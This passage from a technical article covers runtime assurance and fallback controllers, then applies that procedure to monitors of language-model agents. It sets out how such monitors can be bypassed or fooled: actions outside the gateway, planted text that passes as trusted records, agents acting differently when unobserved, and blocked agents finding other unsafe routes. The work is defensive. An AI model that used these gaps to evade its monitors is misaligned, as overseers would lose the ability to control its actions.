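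They repeated this for different ranges of path curvature. While the robot drives, the decision module uses only the results for the curvatures ahead, so it can allow states from which the robot might not recover on a sharper bend. The proofs took about 100 minutes for each version of the trusted controller. Over 81,749 cycles of 50 milliseconds each, the run-time check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, which is a measured maximum, not a proven limit.

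To test the switch, Jäger and colleagues reversed the advanced controller's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs using the equations of motion from the proofs, predicting one cycle ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. The next table shows the largest deviations on circular paths in simulations with wheel slip and on the real robot.

| How far ahead the module predicts | Simulation with wheel slip | Real robot |
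|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The equations leave out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration, so the real robot responds to the trusted controller later than the proofs allow. This made S in the timing condition longer than the designers had assumed. Predicting half a second ahead was enough in the simulation, but on the real robot only the 0.75-second prediction kept every configuration within the limit. Jäger and colleagues found that margin by trial and error and want to replace it by including the missing effects in the proofs.

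### What the fallback assumes

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex system is guaranteed to stay safe only if the trusted controller and the decision module execute correctly. The original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If both controllers and the decision module run on one computer, an operating system crash disables all three.

The designer needs to know how likely the fallback is to fail under the conditions that trigger it. Suppose a taxiing aircraft's fallback is to steer slowly back to the centre line using the camera, and that this fails in 1 of 1,000 tests in clear weather and 300 of 1,000 in fog. If fog triggers the alarm, the relevant failure rate is 30%. Braking to a halt doesn't depend on the camera, but it may fail if the runway is covered in ice.

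It helps to list the events that can trigger the fallback and check whether each one also breaks something the fallback needs, such as a sensor, power supply, network connection or model. If an event does, the system needs a second fallback for it. Tests should start the fallback with the triggering fault present, since a test in normal conditions gives little evidence about whether that fault would also disable the fallback.

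A failed ModelPlex check shows that the system has departed from its model. If the recoverable region was calculated from the same model, the decision module can no longer rely on it, and the system should switch immediately to the fallback that depends least on the model.

Experts disagree about how much of the fallback to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that puts most of the verification effort into the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic. This is easiest when the backup is simple, as in Auto GCAS, which uses a predefined roll and pull to prevent aircraft from flying into the ground. The other school does not assume that the backup is safe.

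*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup controller with run-time checks. This allows backups that are hard to verify, such as neural networks. In one case study, neural networks provably avoid collisions between F-16 aircraft even though they sometimes output unsafe commands. According to Jäger and colleagues, such designs check whole sequences of commands at run time and use a stored safe sequence if a check takes too long. The designer no longer has to trust the backup controller, but does have to trust the model used in the checks and needs a stored sequence that is still safe when a check times out.

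A decision module also relies on assumptions about other components. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each component's switching rule from that component's assume-guarantee contract. A monitor that checks the contract's assumption can therefore signal when the switching rule is no longer justified.

### One strategy for each set of assumptions

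A single fallback often gives up more guarantees than necessary. If one door in a flat stays shut, a cleaning robot can still clean the other rooms. Krishna and colleagues therefore prepare one strategy for every subset of the assumptions. Each strategy achieves as many guarantees as possible when only that subset holds, and leaves the environment able to fulfil all the assumptions. For example, the robot may not block a door and then skip the room because the door is closed.

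At run time, the program combines the scores from the asymptotic liveness monitors into a weight for each subset and chooses a strategy at random according to these weights. The weight of a non-empty subset B is (1 + d)/(1 − d). Here d is the lowest score in B minus either the highest score outside B or a correction term of 1/ln(3 + t), whichever is larger, and t is the number of steps so far. The empty subset gets its weight from a separate monitor that tracks whether any of the assumptions still recurs.

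Suppose that after 1,000 steps door 1 has a score of 0.9, door 2 has a score of 0.1, and the separate monitor has a score of 0.9. The correction term is 0.145. The weight for "only door 1 keeps opening" is 7.2, and the weight for "both do" is 0.9. The program therefore chooses the door 1 strategy with about 86% probability and the strategy for both doors with 11% probability. The other two strategies share the remaining 3%.

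Krishna and colleagues prove that the program eventually settles on the right strategy if two conditions hold. First, the system's behavior must not affect which assumptions hold, as long as that behavior leaves them all possible. An opponent who opens a door only when the robot is far away violates this condition. Second, every assumption that holds must recur within bounded intervals.

In simulations of 12 small benchmarks with two or three assumptions each, the probability of the right strategy reportedly rose above 99% and stayed there after an average of 72 to 274 steps. The printed formula cannot produce these figures. At step 274 the correction term is still 0.178, which limits the probability of any subset to about 94%, and the limit does not reach 99% until after roughly 10²⁰ steps. The prototype must therefore calculate the weights differently, and anyone who implements the method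 should measure its convergence again.

Even the reported speed is too slow for urgent dangers. At 2 seconds per step, 72 to 274 steps take between two and a half and nine minutes. That delay is acceptable when a cleaning robot tries a closed door a few times too often. The number of strategies also doubles with each added assumption.

### Controllers that tolerate violations

A controller that behaves acceptably when an assumption fails doesn't need to detect the failure. This matters most for liveness assumptions, because no finite run can show that one has failed. In *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues specify how many guarantees a system must meet for each number of violated assumptions, then construct a controller that meets that specification.

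Their example has five philosophers at a round table who share a chopstick with each neighbour and need two chopsticks to eat. The assumption is that anyone who eats eventually stops being hungry. A standard synthesis tool produced a schedule that meets all the guarantees when this is true. But if philosopher 1 is always hungry, philosophers 1 and 3 eat forever and the other three starve. In a better schedule, philosophers 3 and 4 take turns, and only philosopher 1's two neighbours starve. This schedule works without any need to establish that philosopher 1 will never stop eating.

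Violations of safety assumptions are visible, so a controller can recover from them one by one. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* describes how Ehlers and Topcu construct controllers that tolerate up to k such violations, provided that a long enough period without violations follows. When tolerating more violations of one assumption means tolerating fewer of another, their method gives the designer the best available combinations. The tool in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) ensures that finitely many violations of safety assumptions cause only finitely many violations of safety guarantees. There could still be a million guarantee violations, so a designer who needs quick recovery also has to specify a limit.

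These controllers respond without a detection delay, but they take more work to construct and must allow for the worst possible environment. Krishna and colleagues estimate that their own method takes time singly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees, while combining the approach of Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues with the rule against sabotaging assumptions takes doubly exponential time. On their benchmarks, their tool was faster in eight of 12 cases, and in one of these the combined method had not finished after an hour. It makes sense to build tolerance into guarantees whose failure does harm quickly, and to use adaptation where a delay is acceptable.

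### The cost of a false alarm

Stricter bounds on false alarms mean fewer unnecessary fallbacks but later alarms. If harm accumulates steadily after a violation, the designer can choose the bound that minimises the expected cost. Let p be the probability that the assumption fails during a deployment, h the cost of each event between the failure and the alarm, C the cost of an unnecessary fallback, g the log-growth of the evidence per event, and α the false-alarm bound. The expected cost is approximately

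(1 − p)αC + p · h · ln(1/α)/g.

For small p, it is lowest when α is about ph/(gC). With p = 0.01, h = $100, C = $10,000 and g = 0.05, this gives a bound of 0.002.

| False-alarm bound | Average delay in events | Expected cost of false alarms | Expected cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | $495 | $60 | $555 |
| 0.01 | 92 | $99 | $92 | $191 |
| 0.002 | 124 | $20 | $124 | $144 |
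| 0.001 | 138 | $10 | $138 | $148 |
| 0.000001 | 276 | less than $1 | $276 | $276 |

The total changes little between 0.002 and 0.001, so rough cost estimates are enough. The calculation treats the bound as the actual false-alarm probability, so it may overstate the cost of false alarms. It doesn't apply if the harm comes all at once. If an accident happens 100 events after the violation, any bound stricter than about 0.007 makes the average delay too long, whatever a false alarm costs. The designer should therefore exclude the bounds that fail the timing condition before comparing costs.

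C also has to include any danger from the fallback itself. Braking hard on a motorway for no reason can cause a collision, so the harm from a false alarm there is far greater than the lost time.

Jäger and colleagues' robot shows the same trade-off in an exact check. To estimate the curvature ahead, the decision module fits a circle to nearby points on the path. With a small window, noise in the points caused false alarms, but a large window can miss the start of a sharp bend. They chose the large window, but a sudden change in the planned path still caused a false alarm that lasted one cycle. Requiring two alarms in a row would have prevented it but added 50 milliseconds to D.

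### Returning to normal operation

If the system returns to the advanced controller as soon as the alarm stops, it may switch back and forth rapidly. This wears out machinery and can be unsafe even if each controller is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires the trusted controller to stay in charge for a minimum time, called the dwell time, so that the system can settle. The dwell time should delay only the return to the advanced controller and never the switch to the fallback.

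Jäger and colleagues instead return control to the advanced controller when the robot is back in a small region around the path. They can shrink this region further to leave a gap, called hysteresis, between the conditions for switching away and switching back. In their simulations, the size of the gap made no systematic difference. On the real robot, they injected between five and ten faults for each combination of controller and curvature, yet some combinations had more than 25 interventions. This suggests that control passed back and forth during some faults. If the robot returns to its path while the advanced controller's steering is still reversed, it will soon leave the path again.

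Returning to the advanced controller therefore requires evidence about what caused the switch as well as about the current state. If an assumption failed, it must first pass the reinstatement checks from the previous section. Meanwhile, the advanced controller can run in the background while the decision module checks its proposals without carrying them out. If the controller keeps proposing actions that the module would reject, it isn't ready to return.

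Some faults will pass these checks and then reappear. Doubling the dwell time after each failed return reduces the number of failed returns. With a first dwell time of ten seconds, a persistent fault leads to six returns in about ten and a half minutes, compared with 63 if the dwell time stays the same. After a fixed number of failed returns, the system should stay in the fallback until a person has investigated.

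### Stopping or continuing

Stopping usually relies on few assumptions and is easy to test. When one assumption fails, others that may share its cause become more doubtful, and a system that continues will keep acting on them. Reduced modes of operation are often the least tested part of a system, and operators may get used to them and postpone the repair.

But stopping works as a fallback only if the system is safe when stopped. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying, and a ventilator has to keep a patient breathing. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* describes a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. If 100 or more planes arrive at once, the assumption fails, but it would be far more dangerous for the system to stop serving all planes than to respond a little more slowly.

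Continuing also makes sense when the failed assumption affects only part of the task. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, have robots detect a violated safety assumption during a task and relax it. Their program then suggests new skills that would make the task achievable again. Until someone implements those skills, the robot needs another safe behaviour.

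Designers can make this choice separately for each function by applying the retention rule to actions. A function may continue if its safety still follows from assumptions that have not been refuted during the run. A delivery robot that has lost its satellite position could keep avoiding pedestrians with its own sensors while it drives to the kerb, but it should not start another delivery. If a function is no longer justified but stopping it is dangerous, the designer has to compare the two risks before deployment, because D + S leaves no time for this during the run.

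## Applying the procedure to monitors of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to read a file, issue a refund or send a message. The natural place for a monitor is between the model and its tools, where it can stop a call before it takes effect. Published monitors of this kind are good at checking the agent's actions against a policy, but they check their own assumptions much less. Most assume, without checking, that every action reaches them and is labelled correctly.

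The evidence for their performance is also thin. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. It gives seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, since each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

### How the monitors work

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, intervenes while the model is still writing a tool call. The developer writes rules such as "authenticate the user before opening an order". A solver checks whether the proposed call would break a rule, given the calls so far. If it would, Agent-C makes the model rewrite the call until the call complies or the model reaches a retry limit. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Agent-C raised conformance to the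 policy from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write each rule as an assume-guarantee contract. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. They tested their monitor, ContrAgent, on customer-service tasks, some of which the written procedure forbids. It raised the share of forbidden tasks handled safely from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks went from 91% to 90%. A second language model acting as a guard was equally safe but cut success on permitted tasks to 24%.

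VIGIL, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), monitors agents that use skills, which are installable packages of instructions and scripts. A language model translates each skill's written rules into formal ones, and a solver checks the sequence of tool calls against them. On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL flagged 69 of the 72 that broke a rule and 8 of the 80 that did not. AgentSpec, an older monitor that judges each action as the agent proposes it, flagged 34 of the 72.

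*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) predicts violations before they occur. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and estimates from recorded runs how often the agent moves from any one combination of facts to any other. The monitor uses these frequencies to compute the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. In simulated driving, it gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning at a threshold that raised no false alarms. For household agents, prompting the model again after an alarm reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and preserved 80.4% of task completion. Halting the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but lowered task completion further.

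The fifth study, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), checked recorded runs from three benchmarks instead of running agents. It used MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal rules. AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in the data that an agent reads, STAC chains harmless-looking calls into a harmful sequence, and R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe. Five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action, caught 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC chains, but also fired on 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so the rules could only detect that an action was of a risky type. On R-Judge, the rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, because the harm there mostly lies in what a text says, and 16.3% of the safe ones.

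### Actions that never reach the monitor

Li and colleagues explicitly assume a complete record of tool calls. VIGIL treats anything missing from the record as not having happened. If the record omits a validation step that took place, VIGIL raises a false alarm about the next step. If the record omits a forbidden action, VIGIL reports that the run is safe.

One of VIGIL's misses shows how this happens without any fault in the recording. The agent ran a script that was supposed to make an encrypted archive. The script instead wrote an unencrypted one, then deleted the original file without first running the integrity check that the policy required. VIGIL recorded only the tool call that started the script, so it had no evidence of what the script did.

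Xiao and colleagues also trust the surrounding software to report events faithfully, and they treat defending this channel as out of scope. This trust can be misplaced even in a laboratory. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had mistakenly believed some test environments were isolated.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, goes further. In his system, AgenticRV, a gap in the delivery of events marks the affected monitor as out of step, so that the program does not rely on its outdated state. The designer then chooses whether an action goes ahead when a required verdict is missing. This check can detect an event lost on its way to the monitor, but not an action that bypassed the instrumented tools altogether. Ferrando proves that a monitor prevents every unsafe effect if four conditions hold:

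- Every effect passes through a point where the program can stop it.
- Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so each decision uses the true history.
- A mandatory monitor rejects every unsafe action.
- A rejection or a failure of the monitor really does stop the action.

The proof is short, and most of the work in applying it is to establish the first condition.

### Labels and unfamiliar tools

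A monitor has to decide which calls are destructive before it can apply a rule about "destructive actions". Kekatos and colleagues labelled tools by keywords in the tools' names, and these labels exactly matched hand-made ones for 47 of 54 tools. An earlier version had treated "ack" in a name as a sign of an approval, which wrongly matched Slack tools. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

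Formal rules can also produce wrong labels. One τ-bench policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The condition Kamath and colleagues print for it accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking that such a card exists or belongs to the customer. The refund tool may check this itself, but then the rule depends on the tool. A conformance of 100% therefore means that the agent obeyed the formulas, but not necessarily the policy they were meant to express.

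The five systems treat unfamiliar events differently.

| System | What happens with something unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| Agent-C | The formal model fixes the set of tools before the run, so a tool added later is outside the model |
| ContrAgent | A test for a named tool is false for every other tool, so a rule about "refund" does not apply to a new tool that also pays refunds |
| VIGIL | A term in a rule that matches nothing in the run counts as false; the program reports clauses that it cannot translate |
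| ProbGuard | A transition absent from the recorded runs gets a small probability if the domain's rules allow it |
| Offline study | A tool whose name matches no keyword produces no event |

Xiao and colleagues do not define a separate value for a tool that no contract mentions. In the offline study, 136 of the 483 STAC chains ended in an action outside the five risky types, and the rules missed exactly those 136.

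ContrAgent and VIGIL thus often treat "unknown" as "false". *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) also does this. Its monitor never counts a record without a known location as outside its permitted area. Whether this is cautious depends on the fact. It is safe to treat a message as not approved when its approval status is unknown, but dangerous to treat a file as not confidential when nobody knows whether it is. The designer should therefore choose, for each fact, the default that makes an alarm more likely.

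VIGIL may still work when a tool is renamed because it translates its rules using the names that occur in the run. The translation takes about 4 seconds and the check 0.27 seconds, so Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules for each skill. A stored rule would still contain the old name, so it might not apply to the renamed tool.

### Evidence that an attacker can write

Monitors with memory can use better rules than "flag every payment". Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flags a payment only if the payee never appeared in the account's earlier records. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rule reduced alarms on harmless runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%.

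The rule relies on the earlier records being genuine. When the researchers planted one line that resembled a directory entry, the monitor accepted the attacker's account as familiar in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. For a similar rule about message recipients, the figure was 99%. The planted line only changed what the monitor treated as familiar, so no language model had to be deceived.

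The fix was to trust a payee only if a lookup made by the agent itself had returned the name. The same planted lines then no longer deceived the monitor in any run, and detection and false alarms did not change. The two versions of the rule had behaved identically on runs without planted text, so an ordinary benchmark could not have revealed the weakness. The fix still fails if an attacker controls the service that answers the lookup.

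### When an assumption fails or the agent changes

ContrAgent comes closest to the procedure of the earlier sections, because it checks each contract's assumption A and guarantee G separately. Checking only the formula "if A then G" would hide a failed assumption, because the formula becomes true when A fails. ContrAgent blocks the first event after which either A or G can no longer hold, and reports which one failed. If that event is a tool's answer, ContrAgent can keep it from the agent, but the tool has already acted.

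ContrAgent simplifies the formulas step by step instead of building the complete state machines, so it can raise an alarm later than the first refuting prefix. The paper's main results measure how well ContrAgent handles permitted and forbidden tasks, not how often an assumption failed or how quickly the monitor detected the failure.

ContrAgent's rules do not depend on which language model drives the agent. With a weaker model, safety stayed at 98% under ContrAgent but fell from 94% to 45% for an agent that only had the procedure in its prompt. ProbGuard's estimates do depend on the model, because they describe the behaviour recorded in the training runs. Wang and colleagues' bound on the estimation error accounts for having too few recorded runs, but not for a later change in the agent.

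The betting tests from the section on statistical checks can look for such a change. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 recorded steps, or about 17%. Suppose a new model does so 40% of the time. With the best possible bets, the log of the evidence grows by 0.15 per visit to this state, so raising an alarm with a false-alarm bound of 0.001 takes about 46 visits. If the agent rarely visits a state, the monitor's probabilities for that state could stay wrong for months.

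### A design for an agent that reads files and sends messages

Suppose a company's agent reads files from a shared drive and sends messages. Once it has read a confidential file, it must not send anything outside the company unless a person has approved that exact message. A gateway holds the passwords for the drive and the mail server, and consults the monitor before each action. The monitor stores a list of approved messages and one bit that records whether the agent has read a confidential file. If the bit is set, the monitor blocks any outside message that is not on the list.

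Messages within the company are harder to monitor, because no exact rule can capture what makes their content harmful. A learned model like ProbGuard's estimates each message's risk. A person reviews the messages it rates as risky, plus a random 2% of the rest. The company considers 2% enough because the agent rarely misbehaved in tests before deployment.

This design depends on five assumptions.

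| Assumption | Class | Check | Verdict if the check fails | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every read and send passes through the gateway and reaches the monitor in order | Ordering rule, if a second source records the actions | Sequence numbers; the mail server's own log | "No violation" becomes inconclusive | Hold all outside messages for approval |
| 2. The labels "confidential", "outside" and "approved" are correct | Hidden state | Exact test for missing labels; a person relabels a random sample | "No violation" becomes inconclusive | Treat every file as confidential |
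| 3. The tools do what their descriptions say | Hidden state | Fingerprint of each tool's code and description; probes | Out-of-model for verdicts about that tool | Disable the tool |
| 4. The learned risk model still fits the agent | Probability | Model identifier; betting test | Suspend "low risk" | A person reviews every internal message |
| 5. The agent behaves the same whether or not anyone observes it | Comparison of runs | Trials with and without signs of observation | "Low risk" is conditional from the start | Review a larger random sample |

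**Missing events.** If the monitor receives event 39 and then event 41, event 40 may have been a read of a confidential file, so the monitor must set the bit. It could also have been an approval, in which case a verdict of "violation" would be wrong too. Giving approvals their own sequence numbers solves this, because the monitor can then check that no approval is missing.

Sequence numbers cannot reveal an action that bypassed the gateway. A message in the mail server's log that the gateway never handled refutes the first assumption, but the message has already been sent. Under the timing condition, a check that runs after an irreversible action is too late for that action. The protection against bypassing is that only the gateway has the passwords, and the log shows when this has failed.

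The monitor treats unlabeled files as confidential and unfamiliar addresses as external. It accepts an approval only in response to a request that the gateway sent to a person, so a sentence in a file claiming "this message is approved" has no effect. The same remedy worked for the planted payees.

Wrong labels are harder to find than missing ones. If a person relabels 200 randomly chosen files and finds no error, that is evidence against an error rate of 1.5% or more, by the same arithmetic as for probes. One wrong label on an important file can still do harm, so the agent should have no access to the most sensitive folders.

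A fingerprint reveals any change to a tool's code or description on the company's own machines, but not a change inside a service that someone else runs. The gateway therefore sends a test message every hour and checks that exactly one copy arrives, at the right address. If a test fails, the verdicts on all messages since the last successful test are in doubt. VIGIL's archive script suggests that the agent should also be limited to running scripts where they have no access to the drive or the network.

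**The risk model.** The gateway can usually detect when the language model is replaced, because the provider's answers carry a model identifier. If the identifier changes, the program should suspend the "low risk" verdicts without waiting for statistical evidence. The betting test is for changes that happen under the same identifier.

A new model can also weaken a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. A company that relied on such a monitor would need to remeasure the monitor's detection rate for each new model.

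**Behaviour when unobserved.** No single run can refute the fifth assumption, because the assumption is about how the agent's behaviour in one situation compares with what it would have done in another. Recorded runs cannot settle it either, because recording is a form of observation. Testers can secretly record the agent with and without signs that someone is watching, and compare its behaviour.

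Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs with such signs and 3% of runs without them. A standard test at the 5% significance level needs about 770 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A significant difference is a good reason to drop the assumption. If the test finds no significant difference, the agent may still be responding to a sign that the testers did not think of, or the difference may be too small to detect.

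The company should therefore show "low risk" as conditional on this assumption from the first day. It should also choose the size of the random review to allow for the assumption being false. If the agent sends ten harmful messages that the risk model rates as harmless, a 2% review has only an 18% chance of catching at least one of them. Reviewing 26% raises this chance to 95%. This takes much more reviewer time, but it works whatever the agent does, as long as the agent cannot predict which messages a person will read.

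The rule about outside messages depends on neither the risk model nor equal behaviour, so its verdicts remain valid if either assumption fails. This is the main reason to put irreversible actions under an exact rule and use the learned model only to decide where people should spend their time.

### Breaking each assumption on purpose

The company now has to test whether the checks work. Ferrando's experiments are a good starting point because he removed information from working monitors. The rule was that a report about an incident needs approval for that incident, and the tests contained six unsafe reports and two safe ones. With complete information, the monitors blocked all six unsafe reports and neither safe one. When he removed the incident numbers, the monitors let through a report about one incident because there was an approval for another. When he removed the events from the program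 that recorded approvals, the monitors blocked both safe reports. Missing information can therefore make a monitor too lenient or too strict, so a test has to count both kinds of error.

For each assumption, the tester causes a fault at a known event and records three things:

- the number of missed violations, meaning forbidden actions that took effect
- the delay between the fault and the alarm, in events and in seconds
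- the number of wrongly kept verdicts, meaning those that the program still displays after the alarm although they depended on the broken assumption

In the simplest test, the agent reads a public file, reads a confidential file and then tries to send a message outside the company. The tester deletes the record of the second read. Without sequence numbers, the monitor finds the bit unset and lets the message through, which is a missed violation. With sequence numbers, the number on the request to send reveals the gap before the gateway releases the message, so the delay is one event and no violation is missed. If the screen still shows "no violation" after the gap, the tester counts one wrongly kept verdict.

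Running each fault with the check switched off, as in this example, is worth the effort, because if the monitor still catches the violation without the check, the test provides no evidence about the check.

| Fault | What should catch it | Expected delay | What must happen to the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the record of a confidential read | Gap in the sequence numbers | One event | "No violation" becomes inconclusive |
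| Send a message without the gateway | Mail server's log | Until the next comparison, after the message has gone | "No violation" becomes inconclusive |
| Remove a file's label | Test for missing labels | None | The monitor treats the file as confidential |
| Rename the message tool | List of known tools | None; the gateway holds the first call | Earlier verdicts stay |
| Make the message tool send a second copy elsewhere | Hourly probe | Up to an hour | Verdicts on messages since the last good probe become doubtful |
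| Plant text that resembles an approval | Match with the gateway's own requests | None | The message stays blocked |
| Replace the model but keep its identifier | Betting test | Tens to thousands of events | Program suspends "low risk" |
| Remove the signs of observation | Nothing within one run | About 770 runs per condition for the difference above | "Low risk" has carried its condition from the start |

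The second and fifth faults will produce missed violations even if every check works as designed. The company should decide in advance how many missed violations it can accept. If it can accept none, adjusting the checks will not be enough, and it has to make missed violations impossible, for example by holding messages until the mail server's log and the next probe show no fault.

One success per fault is weak evidence, so each fault needs as many independent trials as the arithmetic for probes requires. The tester should vary when the fault occurs, including at the last event of a run. Some trials should delete several events in a row, and some should combine two faults.

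Other trials need no fault. The tester runs the agent on ordinary work and counts how many legitimate messages the monitor delays. The tester should also check that the system recovers after blocking a message, because, as Ferrando points out, a monitor that treats a blocked attempt as a permanent violation will reject every later request. To check this, the tester waits until the gateway blocks an unapproved message, then has a person approve a different one and confirms that it goes out.

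Testers cannot take these trials directly from the existing attack benchmarks. Kekatos and colleagues found that none of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, and that only 3 of the 483 STAC chains contain one before the harmful step. Neither benchmark records real times. In 52.5% of the τ-bench runs, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything, but these runs contain no labelled attacks. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the approval it relies on and whether its source is trusted. A company that logs these fields from the beginning can turn its own runs into tests.

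Replaying recorded runs takes few resources and is repeatable, but it cannot show how an agent reacts to being blocked. A live agent may look for another way to finish its task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Agent-C's results on the same benchmark are far better, perhaps because it steers the model towards a permitted call instead of only refusing the forbidden one. The studies used different set-ups, so neither result can be used to predict how a new agent will behave.

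At least some trials should use the live agent and let it continue after the monitor blocks an action, so that the tester can record what the agent tries next and whether it finishes the task within the rules. The tester has to repeat these trials whenever the model, the tools or the policy changes, since each change can invalidate an assumption that passed its test before.
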